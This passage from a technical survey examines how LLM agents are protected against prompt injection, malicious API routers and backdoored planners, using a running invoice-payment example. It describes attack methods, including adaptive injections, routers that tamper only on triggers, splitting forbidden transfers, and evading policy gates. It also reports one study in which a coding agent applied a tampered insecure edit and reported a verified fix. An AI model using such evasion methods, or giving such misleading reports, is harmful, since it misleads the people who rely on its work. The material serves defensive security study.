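| Basic, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

These FIDES figures do not include typed outputs, which Costa and colleagues left out because few of the tasks needed them.

The result of zero successful attacks is weaker evidence than it looks, at least for newer designs, because *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that every model it tested resisted all 105 of AgentDojo's Slack attacks even with the policies switched off. Adaptive attacks are a better test. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite its injections based on which earlier ones had worked. Filters that had stopped the fixed attacks let some of the rewritten ones through, while designs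 that track information flow were the most resistant, since rewording a text doesn't change where it came from. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models.

That loss is the main objection to containment, and it grows when the agent must change its plan during a task. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) count only 6 tasks that require replanning among AgentDojo's 97, and they present a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require it. CaMeL let no attack succeed on this benchmark, but it also completed none of the tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. GPT-4o without a defence completed 53%. With GPT-4o, DRIFT, which starts from a plan and has a model check departures from it, completed 30% of the tasks and let 0.8% of attacks succeed, compared with 37.8% without a defence.

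Some of the drop in completed tasks occurs because the model has trouble working with the added security mechanisms. In tests with MiniMax-M2.7, *MetaPermit* (2026) counted 5,581 attacked runs in which CaMeL blocked the attack but left the user's task unfinished. In 4,706 of them, the agent made at most two tool calls, usually fetching the data and then stopping. When Costa and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a stronger reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, the share of travel tasks FIDES completed rose from 41% to 68%.

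Designers can also make the restrictions more precise. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced an output and drops the labels of the rest. With this method, no attack call got past the policy that guards against untrusted inputs. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that confining sensitive tools to particular agents can reduce the loss, though its analysis did not use a language model.

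Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, reply that the usual comparison is unfair because it credits an undefended agent for tasks that a sensible company would not let it finish alone. Real products ask a person before consequential actions. The researchers therefore counted the AgentDojo tasks that each agent completed without needing any approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the basic agent completed 24.3%, FIDES 50.1%, and their own system, PRUDENTIA, 59.1%. PRUDENTIA gives the planner the policies to help it avoid plans that would break them. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data once, so a to-do list with ten items needs one approval instead of ten.

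The reply works well for security, but it does not cover unintentional errors. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that these checks can replace a person's approval as a defence against attacks, but that a person may still be needed to catch a misread amount. Vouching for an entire email would also be a bad idea for the invoice agent, since an attacker could have written it.

### Learning the limits from past runs

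Agent-Sentry (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues) learns from an agent's earlier runs and needs no hand-written policies. Its first check sorts actions into allowed, blocked and unclear, based on the order of the tool calls and the origin of each argument. For unclear actions, a second check accepts sensitive values, such as account numbers, if they appeared in legitimate runs and come from a trusted source. A model judges the remaining actions by comparing them with the user's request.

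Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of injections and allowed 95.1% of legitimate runs when it was fitted and tested on the same runs. When Sequeira and colleagues tested it on runs they had kept out of the fitting, it blocked 93.2% and allowed 87.1%. When they fitted it to a larger set of generated runs and tested it on the benchmarks' own tasks, it blocked 95.0% but allowed only 79.1%. This last result is probably the best guide to a new deployment. In the same comparison, CaMeL blocked 99.3%, allowed 31.0%, and took 26.6 seconds per run, compared with 5.5 seconds for Agent-Sentry.

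At a block rate of 93.2%, an attacker whose injections would hijack the undefended agent needs about ten independent attempts for an even chance of success. The invoice agent is also vulnerable to a fake invoice that looks like a real one apart from the account number, which Sequeira and colleagues say their judge will not reliably stop. Agent-Sentry also relies on the agent's own model to report where each argument came from and verifies only part of the report, whereas CaMeL's interpreter records origins in code.

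### When the planner is the bad call

CaMeL and FIDES both trust the planner. If training has left a hidden behaviour in the planner's weights, or an API router alters the program it returns, that program may contain an unrequested payment of €20,000 to an account number. Value tracking doesn't catch this. In the scheme that Nikolaou and colleagues use, a value written directly into the program gets the highest level of trust.

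Their own addition, CaMeLoT, catches some bad plans by checking the program before any of it runs. It converts the program into a finite set of states and examines every path through them. A builder can require, for example, that no path reaches a payment before the matching step. That rule would catch the planner fault that did so much damage in the fault-injection table. If a path breaks the rule, CaMeLoT returns the program to the planner for repair. Because it allows for loops that repeat any number of times, it sometimes rejects a safe program. If the planner keeps the matching step but writes in a false account number, the program would still pass.

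A simpler remedy for the invoice agent is to remove the planner. The agent's steps are the same every time, so a programmer can write the short program once. The objection about usefulness also mostly doesn't apply, because the job never requires the agent to change its plan.

An agent whose steps vary needs a gate that checks each action without relying on any of its models. In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat the model as an attacker that has access to every rule and may split a forbidden transfer into smaller ones that look harmless. Their system translates each proposed action into logical constraints, and a solver, a program that checks whether a set of constraints can all be true at once, rejects any action that conflicts with the rules. In a test with multi-step transfers, no attack succeeded, the gate blocked no legitimate transfer, and the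 solver took 0.44 milliseconds on average. However, Wu and colleagues tested only two scenarios, and the guarantee holds only if the agent cannot bypass the gate and the rules express what the builder meant.

The rules also have to check more than where a value came from. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* includes 50 attacks in which the wrong value came from a trusted source, such as when the user asked for their manager and the agent took the legal team's address from the company directory. A defence that checked only origins allowed all 50. Accepting only values that appeared word for word in the request stopped all 50 but also refused 16 of 50 legitimate requests. Using a registry to look up whom or what the request referred to stopped every attack and completed every legitimate request.

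The designs therefore tolerate different bad calls:

| Design | Bad call it contains | Harm still possible | What must work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual model | Reader | False values in planned steps | Planner, orchestrator |
| CaMeL | Reader | Wrong branch, or false values that a policy allows | Planner, interpreter, policies |
| FIDES | Reader, or a planner that has opened hostile text | False values that a policy allows | Planner's model, labels, policies |
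| Agent-Sentry | Most calls whose action looks unlike past runs | Actions that look normal, such as paying a realistic fake invoice | Past runs, user's request, reported origins, judge |
| Rule gate | Any call, including the planner | Anything the rules permit | Rules, gate, records they consult |

### The most that the invoice agent can lose

A rule gate lets designers calculate a worst case without knowing how often calls go bad. Suppose the payment account holds €600,000, open purchase orders total €90,000, and the company's accountant notices wrong payments within three days. Assume also that all four calls serve the attacker, but the orchestrator, the rules and the bank connection work correctly. The table shows the most money that could wrongly leave the account.

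| Rules in code | To an outsider | To genuine suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| None | €600,000 | €600,000 |
| At most €20,000 per payment | €600,000 | €600,000 |
| The same, and at most €50,000 per day | €150,000 | €150,000 |
| Supplier register, no limits | €0 | €600,000 |
| Supplier register and both limits | €0 | €150,000 |
| The same, and code pays each open order once, for its stated amount | €0 | €90,000 |

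The limit per payment saves nothing on its own, because 30 payments of €20,000 empty the account. The daily limit works because it gives the accountant time. Adding a delay before each payment leaves the bank makes the formula:

> Largest loss = daily limit × (days until someone notices − days of delay), and never more than the balance.

A one-day delay reduces the €150,000 to €100,000, and a three-day delay reduces it to zero. The drawbacks are that suppliers wait longer for their money and a person has to handle every invoice above €20,000.

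The register protects against an outsider better than any limit does, because it keeps the false account number from reaching the bank. Wrong payments to genuine suppliers are usually recoverable, unless the supplier is the attacker. Under the limit in the last row, such a supplier can collect no more than the value of its own open orders.

These zeros depend on who can edit the register. If the agent has a tool for updating suppliers' bank details, a bad call can enter the attacker's account and then pay it. An employee should make such changes outside the agent, after phoning the supplier on a number the company already had.

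## Verifying that an output came from the model unaltered

The rules that protect the invoice agent work because the company has a record of the right account number. A coding agent has no such record to check against, because nobody has written the correct patch in advance. Its builder can still make a weaker check, that the output the orchestrator is about to act on is the one the model produced. Ordinary web encryption ensures this when the agent connects directly to the model's provider, but not when it connects through an API router.

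### Two encrypted connections with a gap between them

To use a router, a builder changes one setting, the web address where the agent sends its requests. TLS, the encryption that protects ordinary websites, secures the connection from the agent to the router. The router decrypts each request to see which model it is for, attaches an account key for the provider, and forwards the request over a second TLS connection. The response returns over the same two connections. The router therefore holds both the request and the response in plain text and can change either. If it does, the orchestrator still receives a well-formed response from the server the builder chose, so a stricter check of the server's identity would not detect the change.

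Builders use routers to reach many models with one account, switch providers when one fails, save money, or get access from places a provider doesn't serve. In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter, a large router. Of the 25 agents and chat programs where a custom connection made sense, 23 let users set one up.

A request may also pass through several routers in turn. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) gives the example of a reseller that buys access from an aggregator. The aggregator uses OpenRouter, which picks the company that runs the model. The builder configures only the first router and cannot see the rest.

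### What 428 routers did

In April 2026, Liu, Shou and colleagues published *Your Agent Is Mine*, the first systematic measurement of tampering by routers. They bought access to 28 paid routers from online marketplaces and collected 400 free ones from public communities. According to Crosley's summary of the full paper, they ran a coding agent through each router in an isolated environment, executed every tool call that came back, and watched for unexpected network connections and file changes. They also exposed planted cloud credentials and the key to a planted cryptocurrency wallet to the routers.

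| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Put malicious code into a tool call | 1 | 8 |
| Used planted cloud credentials | 0 | 17 |
| Took cryptocurrency from the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

Two of the nine routers that injected code did so only under certain conditions. One injected nothing during the first 50 requests. The other injected code only when the agent was running without human approval on projects in one of two programming languages. A builder who tests a router with ten requests would notice neither, and the researchers may have missed routers with other triggers.

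The overall rate of about 2% therefore understates tampering among the routers tested. It is also weak evidence about large commercial routers, because most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities and none came from enterprise services. The results also don't show whether paying makes a router safer, because one case among 28 paid routers is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 18%.

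An honest router can also forward traffic to a bad one. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured routers as decoys, and other operators soon included them in their own routes. Traffic from 440 coding sessions reached the decoys and exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running tool calls without asking for approval, so it would have run an altered command.

### Checks that see only the delivered response

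Liu and colleagues tested three defences that a builder can install without the provider's help. The first, a *policy gate* that fails closed, blocks commands that download from unlisted websites or install unlisted packages. The second, *anomaly screening*, scores each tool call by how unusual it looks. The third logs every request and response. The table gives the results on synthetic data, as Crosley reports them.

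| Defence | Altered command | Altered package name | Altered only on a trigger | Honest calls stopped or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | 100% blocked | 100% blocked | Not measured | 1.0% |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% flagged | 50.0% flagged | 50.9% flagged | 6.7% |
| Log | Recorded only | Recorded only | Recorded only | None |

The gate's perfect score depends on the attacker not knowing about it. In a second test, every attack designed around the gate got through. Anomaly screening also quickly becomes less effective as the builder lowers the false-alarm rate. At a rate of 1%, it caught 43.5% of altered commands and almost no altered package names. The log doesn't prevent attacks, but after an incident it shows which sessions went through a suspect router.

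Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, tested 400 malicious changes on four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. Without added defences, none of the agents resisted any of the four kinds of tampering. Lists of permitted commands and review by another model helped, but neither reliably stopped the attacks.

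The invoice agent's rules are stronger than this kind of gate because they are more exact. A list of permitted websites allows anything that someone can host on those sites, while the supplier register allows only one account number per supplier. But few agents have tasks that a builder can specify so precisely.

### One altered action field

Luo and colleagues measured what happens when a router changes a single action field after the model produces it. They ran their own copy of new-api, a popular open-source router, with one model each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and two open-weight models, GLM-5.1 and MiniMax-M2.5.

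Two of Luo and colleagues' four benchmarks involve writing code. SWE-bench contains real bug reports from open-source projects, and they used 12 from Django, a framework for building websites. APPS contains programming exercises, and each model received 100 of them. In both benchmarks, the altered field introduced a security weakness into the model's code. Public tests checked whether the code worked, and a hidden test checked whether it was secure.

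| Runs | Django: public tests passed | Django: security test failed | APPS: public tests passed | APPS: passing solutions with the weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 58.1% | 10.5% | 65.4% | 0% |
| Altered | 51.7% | 69.0% | 62.4% | 99.7% |

The APPS result is clearer. The altered solutions passed the public tests almost as often as the unaltered ones, and nearly all of those that passed were insecure. On Django, the public tests passed in only 51.7% of the altered runs, so the 69.0% cannot all be cases in which the public tests still passed, as Luo and colleagues describe them. Given the two figures, between 21% and 52% of the altered runs passed the public tests but failed the security test.

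Running the tests did not expose the alteration. In one Django task, the model correctly fixed how a filter joined pieces of text. The altered edit changed a different line so that the website no longer escaped untrusted text before displaying it, which would let an attacker run scripts in visitors' browsers. The tests checked the code's behaviour but not this protection. With all five models, Claude Code applied the altered edit, ran the tests successfully and reported a verified fix. Its transcript recorded the altered edit as the model's own, so a developer who read it afterwards had no original to compare it with.

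Luo and colleagues' data suggest that such tampering can sometimes be detected after the fact, although they conclude that it cannot. A statistical test that should flag about 5% of unaltered traffic flagged 54.2% of the altered runs. Such a test needs many responses, though, and can flag tampering only after the agent has acted.

The other two benchmarks cover general agent tasks. On the Agent Security Bench (ASB), which simulates ten professional roles, the altered field redirected the agent in 89.1% of tasks. Prompt injection succeeded in 42.6% of tasks when the hostile text was in the user's prompt and 28.1% when it was in data that the agent read. Luo and colleagues caution that these figures are not directly comparable, since only prompt injection depends on the model following the hostile text. On AgentDojo, the altered field succeeded in 72.5% of cases. The agent still completed 50.3%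 of the users' tasks, compared with 11.4% under prompt injection, so a user would have less reason to look for a problem.

The attack also worked against CaMeL, a design in which a planner writes a program and an interpreter runs it. In tests with Claude Opus 4.6 on AgentDojo, the attack succeeded in 74.6% of cases against an undefended agent and in 14.5% against CaMeL. CaMeL's rate was low because the router had altered a separate tool call, and CaMeL acts only on the planner's program. When the router altered the program itself, the success rate rose to 50.1%. CaMeL trusts the planner's program, so its interpreter ran the added instruction like any other. CaMeL also completed only 37.9% of user tasks, compared with 87.2% for an undefended agent that was not under attack.

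### Signing the action fields

Luo and colleagues propose a remedy, sign-c, that uses digital signatures. The holder of a private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce one. The scheme needs two small programs: a *gateway* on the provider's side, which holds the private key, and a *shim* next to the agent, which checks signatures. The router sits between them.

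1. The gateway reduces the model's response to a standard form, which lists the tool calls in order, each with its identifier, name and arguments, and adds the reason the model stopped. It leaves out the explanatory text and the billing data.
2. It computes a *hash* of this form, a short fingerprint that in practice changes whenever the form does. It also computes one for the request.
3. It combines the two hashes with the session and turn numbers and signs the result.
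4. The shim repeats the calculation with the request it sent and the response it received. It passes the response to the agent only if everything matches and the signature is valid.

In symbols, the gateway signs

> *b* = ⟨*s*, *t*, *H*(*κ*(*q*)), *H*(*κ*(*c*))⟩

where *s* is the session, *t* the turn, *q* the request, *c* the action fields, *κ* the reduction to standard form and *H* the hash function.

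Each component blocks a different kind of tampering. Suppose the invoice agent's drafter orders a payment of €14,800. If the router changes the account number, the hash of the action fields no longer matches. If it resends last week's signed payment order, the session and turn don't match. If it changes the request so that the model writes a different payment order, the hash of the request doesn't match.

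The router could also remove the signature and make it look as if the provider doesn't sign responses. To prevent this, the shim *pins* the provider's public key: it stores the key in advance, along with a rule that every response on this route must carry a signature. A missing signature then counts as a failed check. The shim must get the key without relying on the router, either directly from the provider's website or as part of the shim's signed software. The router can then only withhold responses, which stops the agent but doesn't make it act wrongly.

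The signature is computed over a standard form of the response because even honest routers may reorder fields or change the spacing. A signature over the exact bytes would then fail even though the meaning had not changed. If the signature left out any of the action fields, a router could alter them without being detected.

In the tests, sign-c rejected every altered response and none of 694 honest AgentDojo responses. It added a median of 2.97 milliseconds to calls that took a median of 17.8 seconds, or 0.0167%. The delay would be negligible even for a one-second call, at about 0.3%. The false-rejection rate is less certain. Zero in 694 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4% per response, and the test covered only reordered fields and changed spacing. Luo and colleagues did not test responses that a router reassembles from a stream or converts between providers' formats, and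 many routers do both.

Because the signature excludes explanatory text, it doesn't cover the account number if the invoice agent's reader returns it as ordinary text instead of as a tool-call argument. The router can then change the number, and the drafter will copy the false one into a payment order that the provider signs. To prevent this, a builder would have to make every call return its results as tool arguments, or extend the standard form to include the text. A CaMeL program written in the body of a response needs the same extension.

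### Who signs responses now

A builder cannot deploy this scheme alone, because the signature is useful only if the provider holds the key. Luo and colleagues ran both the gateway and the router. When Liu and colleagues published their measurement in April 2026, they knew of no major provider that signed tool calls for customers to check.

That had changed little by the autumn. *Beyond Training* (2026), a September survey of methods for governing AI systems in use, reports that Anthropic signs the text blocks in which its models reason, but the signature is for its own servers to check when a customer sends a block back. OpenAI checks the structure of tool calls but doesn't sign them, and Amazon's Bedrock service keeps audit logs but doesn't sign individual calls. *AIRP Provenance Seal and Register* (Flores, 2026), a draft internet standard from August, likewise assumes that recipients cannot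 establish which model produced a response.

Some smaller services do sign their responses. EigenLabs' documentation page *Verify Signature* states that every EigenAI response carries a signature over a network identifier, the model's name, the prompt and the output. The listed fields don't include a session or turn, so an old answer to the same prompt would still pass. Phala's gateway signs receipts for requests and responses. Its documentation warns that a receipt alone is only the gateway's assertion, and that the evidence available about the model behind the gateway varies by provider.

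The practical alternative is to connect directly to the provider. The invoice agent can do this easily because it makes only four calls per invoice and could send them all to one company. Running one's own router also removes the third party, but adds software to maintain. Crosley describes a flaw in LiteLLM, a widely used open-source router, that let any logged-in user send the router's provider keys to a server of their choice.

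### Routers that cannot read what they carry

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, a system that prevents the router from tampering without requiring anything from the provider. AEGIS uses an *enclave*, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates so that even the machine's owner cannot read or change what runs inside. The hardware also issues an *attestation*, a signed statement containing a hash of the program running in the enclave.

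The router's operator publishes the source code of a small forwarding program. The client, or someone it trusts, reviews the code, builds the program and stores its hash. Before each session, a client-side checker compares this hash with the one in the attestation and sends nothing unless they match. The client's encrypted connection then ends inside the enclave, which forwards each request and response unchanged. The operator still handles accounts and billing but sees only encrypted content.

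This blocked every kind of tampering that Liu and colleagues described. It also protects passwords and other secrets in the requests, which a signature on the response cannot do. For small requests, the relay added a median of 5.7 milliseconds, including 2.0 from the enclave. A one-megabyte request took 52 milliseconds longer.

Clients must now trust the hardware maker and their own review of the code. The forwarding program is only 851 lines long. To test whether AI coding agents could review it, Xie and colleagues planted ten violations of its security rules. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. The operator can still see the size and timing of messages, which may be enough to reconstruct some of the text.

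The protection ends where the enclave forwards the request. Xie and colleagues connected to three services, one of which, OpenRouter, is itself a router and reads the traffic in plain text. To extend the protection all the way to the model, a builder has to allow only destinations that run the model themselves, or require an attestation from each further router.

### Checking which model ran

Both signing and attested routing assume an honest provider. A dishonest one could run a cheaper model than the customer paid for and sign its output. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier test in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models produced outputs statistically incompatible with the published model.

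That test compared many outputs with a reference sample. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to agents by comparing which tools a model chooses, because many services discard the model's text when it calls a tool. Such audits can reveal a lasting substitution but not an occasional altered call. If a router changes one call in 1,000, an audit of 300 calls has a 74% chance of containing no altered calls.

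Another method is to run the request again on a trusted copy of the model. *DiFR* (2025) uses the same *random seed*, the number that fixes the model's random choices, so almost every word should match. From 300 tokens (words or parts of words), it could distinguish a full-precision model from a compressed one almost perfectly. But the checker needs the model's weights, the full input and the seed, and customers of a closed model have none of these in full (Song, *FlashProve-Next*, 2026).

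A *cryptographic proof of inference* avoids this problem. The provider publishes a commitment, a kind of sealed fingerprint of its model, and later proves that the committed model produced a given response, in some systems without revealing the weights. The obstacle is how long proofs take. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares published systems and finds that proofs take about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token, or between 10 seconds and seven and a half minutes for 500 tokens. *Sable* (2026) is 40 to 64 times faster per parameter and token than zkLLM, an earlier system, partly because of faster hardware, but it does not hide the weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) takes milliseconds where zkLLM took 388 seconds, but its proof is much larger and its guarantee does not rest on cryptographic assumptions alone.

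Song's own system leaves the model's normal operation unchanged and afterwards proves only a random sample of the computation. Even so, a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, small by current standards, took 450 seconds to produce, though checking it took about 10 milliseconds. The default settings also accept a response in which just under half of the tokens break the model's rule for choosing them. These settings are enough to expose a provider that routinely substitutes a cheaper model, which is Song's aim, but a dishonest provider could still change one account number undetected. A router could not make that change undetected, because the proof covers the exact response and the router cannot make a new proof.

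| Method | What it establishes | What the builder must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's signature | The key holder sent these action fields in reply to this request | The provider, its key and the shim |
| Attested router | Reviewed code forwarded the response unchanged | The hardware maker, the code review and the provider |
| Statistical audit | The service usually behaves like the named model | The reference sample, and that the service treats audits like other traffic |
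| Re-running the request | A trusted copy gives nearly the same output | Whoever runs the copy |
| Proof of inference | The committed model produced the response, within a set tolerance | The cryptography and the published commitment |

### Valid signatures on bad outputs

None of these methods tests whether an output is right. *AEX* (2026), another proposal for signing responses, states that its signature doesn't prove that an output is true, that no hidden prompt influenced it, or that a particular model produced it.

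Suppose a hidden notice in a supplier's PDF causes the invoice agent's reader to return the attacker's account number, and the drafter writes a payment order with it. Both outputs come from the genuine model in reply to genuine requests. The provider signs them, the shim accepts them, and an attested router delivers them unchanged. The same happens if the reader misreads a digit or if training has left a hidden behaviour in the model's weights. Xie and colleagues expressly exclude the case where a model produces a malicious tool call by itself.

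Signing therefore removes one of the four causes of a bad call. If the signatures cover everything later calls rely on, the invoice agent's builder could delete the sentence in the written fault assumption that allows the connection to alter outputs, but would have to add the provider's signing key to the list of trusted parts. If a wrong payment still occurs, a valid signature on the stored output rules out the router and narrows the search to the model and what it read. The payment rules still have to check a signed account number as strictly as an unsigned one.

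## How many copies are needed and who counts the votes

A valid signature doesn't prove that the account number is right. When a builder has no record to check the number against, an obvious remedy is to run replicas and accept the majority answer. The invoice agent could have three readers instead of one. If two return the same account number and the third returns a different one, ordinary code can discard the third reader's answer.

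Three copies are enough to survive one fault if a trusted program collects their outputs and compares them. Without such a program, the copies have to reach a decision among themselves. That generally takes four copies, which is the number engineers who build replicated computer systems often give.

### Why three generals cannot survive one traitor

Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) proved in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* that four processors are needed to tolerate one faulty one. Lamport later recalled that people had generally assumed three were enough.

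Two years later, Lamport and colleagues restated the problem in terms of generals. A commander sends an order to several lieutenants, and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. A solution must meet two conditions:

1. All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
2. If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order that the commander sent.

In a computer, the commander is the part, such as a sensor, that supplies a value, and the lieutenants are the processors that use that value.

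Suppose there are only two lieutenants, and their messages are unsigned, so a traitor can misreport what someone else said. Lieutenant 1 might face either of these situations:

- The commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack. Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat.
- The commander is a traitor who orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2 is loyal and truthfully tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat.

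Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both situations: "attack" from the commander and "retreat" from Lieutenant 2. In the first situation, the second condition requires Lieutenant 1 to attack. Lieutenant 1 cannot tell the situations apart, so he must also attack in the second situation. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must obey the commander's order to retreat. One loyal lieutenant then attacks while the other retreats, which breaks the first condition. Pease and colleagues prove that further rounds of messages don't help.

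The result extends to larger groups. Suppose some method let 3*f* generals survive *f* traitors. Three generals could then each simulate *f* of them. One traitor among the three would control only *f* simulated generals, so the method would work for three generals and one traitor, which is impossible. Surviving *f* traitors therefore takes at least 3*f* + 1 generals. Accepting approximate agreement doesn't lower the number. Lamport and colleagues show that getting loyal lieutenants to attack within ten minutes of each other is just as hard as getting them to agree exactly.

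### Four generals and nine messages

With a third lieutenant, a simple procedure works.

1. The commander sends an order to each lieutenant.
2. Each lieutenant tells the other two what the order was.
3. Each lieutenant follows the majority of the three reports, and retreats if there is no majority. A missing message counts as "retreat".

If the commander is loyal and orders an attack, a traitorous Lieutenant 3 can tell the others "retreat". But Lieutenants 1 and 2 each receive "attack" twice and "retreat" once, so both attack. The table shows what happens when the commander is the traitor and sends mixed orders.

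| Lieutenant | Order from the commander | Reports from the other two | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attack | Retreat, attack | Attack |
| 2 | Retreat | Attack, attack | Attack |
| 3 | Attack | Attack, retreat | Attack |

All three lieutenants end up with the same set of reports, so they reach the same decision whatever the commander sends.

The procedure takes three messages in the first round and six in the second. To survive two traitors, seven generals need three rounds and 156 messages, unless they combine some of the messages. To vote on what each of them has observed, the generals repeat the procedure with each general in turn as commander.

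With signatures, a traitor can no longer misreport a signed order, so three generals are enough. If a traitorous commander sends one lieutenant a signed order to attack and the other a signed order to retreat, the lieutenants discover the conflict when they show each other their orders. Both then know the commander is the traitor, and both follow a rule fixed in advance, such as retreating.

With signed messages, loyal lieutenants can agree on a commander's order however many traitors there are. A majority vote still requires more loyal voters than traitors, so tolerating *f* traitors takes at least 2*f* + 1 voters. Lieutenants must also still be able to detect a missing message, so this method depends on a known limit on how long messages take.

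### Two, three or four copies

Designers often confuse three counts, all of which assume that at most *f* copies are faulty and that correct copies return the same output.

Among *f* + 1 copies, at least one is correct. If all of them return the same output, that output must be correct. If they differ, code cannot tell which is correct and has to stop. Two readers therefore protect the invoice agent from one bad reader, but the bad reader can still block a payment.

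If at most *f* of 2*f* + 1 copies are faulty, the correct copies outnumber the faulty ones. A trusted voter can accept any output that *f* + 1 copies return, without waiting for copies that never answer. With only 2*f* copies, the faulty ones could force a tie.

| Aim | Copies | If *f* = 1 | If *f* = 2 | Who compares the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a disagreement and stop | *f* + 1 | 2 | 3 | Trusted code |
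| Outvote the faulty copies | 2*f* + 1 | 3 | 5 | Trusted code |
| Agree without a trusted voter | 3*f* + 1 | 4 | 7 | The copies themselves |

A system can run *f* + 1 copies in normal operation and start more only after a failure, as in *ZZ and the Art of Practical BFT Execution* (Wood, Singh and colleagues, 2011). The invoice agent could run two readers and call a third when they disagree. If each reader independently has a 0.1% chance of being bad, the third runs on about 0.2% of invoices, and the average is about 2.002 calls per invoice instead of three.

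The invoice agent needs only 2*f* + 1 copies of its reader to outvote *f* faulty ones, because the readers never exchange messages. Each reader sends one output to the orchestrator and nowhere else, so a faulty reader cannot send conflicting outputs to different receivers. A fourth reader would add cost without raising the number of faults the vote is guaranteed to tolerate.

The orchestrator must also give every copy the same input. Lamport and colleagues point out that even a working clock can give two processors different times if they read it while it is changing. In an agent, copies can receive different inputs when they fetch their own data. If three readers each open a supplier's web page, the website can show each of them a different page, just as a traitorous commander can send each lieutenant a different order. The orchestrator can prevent this by fetching the page once and passing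 the same text to all three.

### When the orchestrator is compromised

Adding readers doesn't help against an attacker who controls the orchestrator, because the attacker can give each reader a different PDF, miscount the votes, or pay without calling a model at all. Having a model compare the outputs creates a milder version of the problem, since the comparison is another model call that may be compromised or misbehaving.

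Replicated services usually put the voter next to the client, the program that asked for the result, so that the voter doesn't become a new single point of failure (Yin, Martin and colleagues, 2003, *Separating Agreement from Execution for Byzantine Fault Tolerant Services*). In the invoice agent, the equivalent place is the payment service, just before the bank. The payment service could require *f* + 1 matching payment orders, each signed by a different copy. A compromised orchestrator could then withhold a payment but not forge the votes for one. The orchestrator could still show every copy the same fake invoice, so the payment service would also need to check orders against the supplier register. The bigger obstacle is that few model providers sign their outputs.

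The other option is to replicate the orchestrator itself. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, presented the best-known method, PBFT. It keeps copies of a service in the same state even if some are malicious, which requires them to handle requests in the same order. If an account holds €20,000 and two invoices for €14,800 arrive, the order determines which supplier gets paid. PBFT works as follows:

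1. The client sends a request to one copy, the *primary*.
2. The primary gives the request a number and sends it to the other copies.
3. The copies tell each other which request they received under that number. Each waits until 2*f* + 1 copies, including the primary, match.
4. They confirm this in another round, so that the order survives a change of primary.
5. Each copy carries out the request and replies to the client, which accepts a result once *f* + 1 copies have returned it.

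Among 3*f* + 1 copies, any two groups of 2*f* + 1 share at least *f* + 1 members. At least one of those shared members is honest, and an honest copy never confirms two different requests under the same number, so the primary cannot get different requests accepted under one number. If the primary stalls, the other copies replace it.

PBFT authenticates its messages but still needs 3*f* + 1 copies, because it is designed for networks like the internet, where messages can take any length of time. Out of *n* copies, *f* may never answer, so the system has to proceed after *n* − *f* replies. But the silent copies may be correct and slow, in which case *f* of the replies come from faulty copies. The other *n* − 2*f* replies must outnumber the faulty ones, so *n* must be greater than 3*f*.

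Castro and Liskov's replicated file system was only 3% slower than a standard one, but that figure leaves out the cost of the extra machines. For an agent, running four copies of every model call would roughly quadruple the bill.

Yin and colleagues reduce the number of copies that must execute each request by separating agreement from execution. Agreeing on the order of requests takes 3*f* + 1 copies, which produce a certificate of the order that any other machine can check. Executing the requests then takes only 2*g* + 1 copies to survive *g* faulty ones. In an agent, four copies of the orchestrator, which is ordinary code that takes little compute, could agree on the order of the work, and only three copies of each model call would have to run.

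Replication also makes it harder to keep data secret, because an attacker only needs to break into the weakest copy. If three companies' models read every invoice, any of the three can leak it. Yin and colleagues add filters that release only replies with enough votes, but these work only if the copies have no other connection to the outside, and copies on other companies' servers do have one.

A company that runs its own invoice agent rarely needs any of this. PBFT better suits several organisations that share an agent but don't trust one another's servers.

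### When correct copies disagree

The limit of *f* faults is an assumption that no voting procedure can enforce. Castro and Liskov assume that copies fail independently. They recommend different software, operating systems, administrators and passwords for each copy to make that assumption plausible under attack. Three calls to one model with the same PDF have none of this separation.

Even a small shared risk can outweigh the independent ones. If three readers each have an independent 0.1% chance of being bad on a given invoice, two or more are bad on about 3 invoices in a million. If one invoice in 10,000 also fools all three at once, the total rises to about 103 in a million. Adding more copies can remove only the 3 that come from independent failures.

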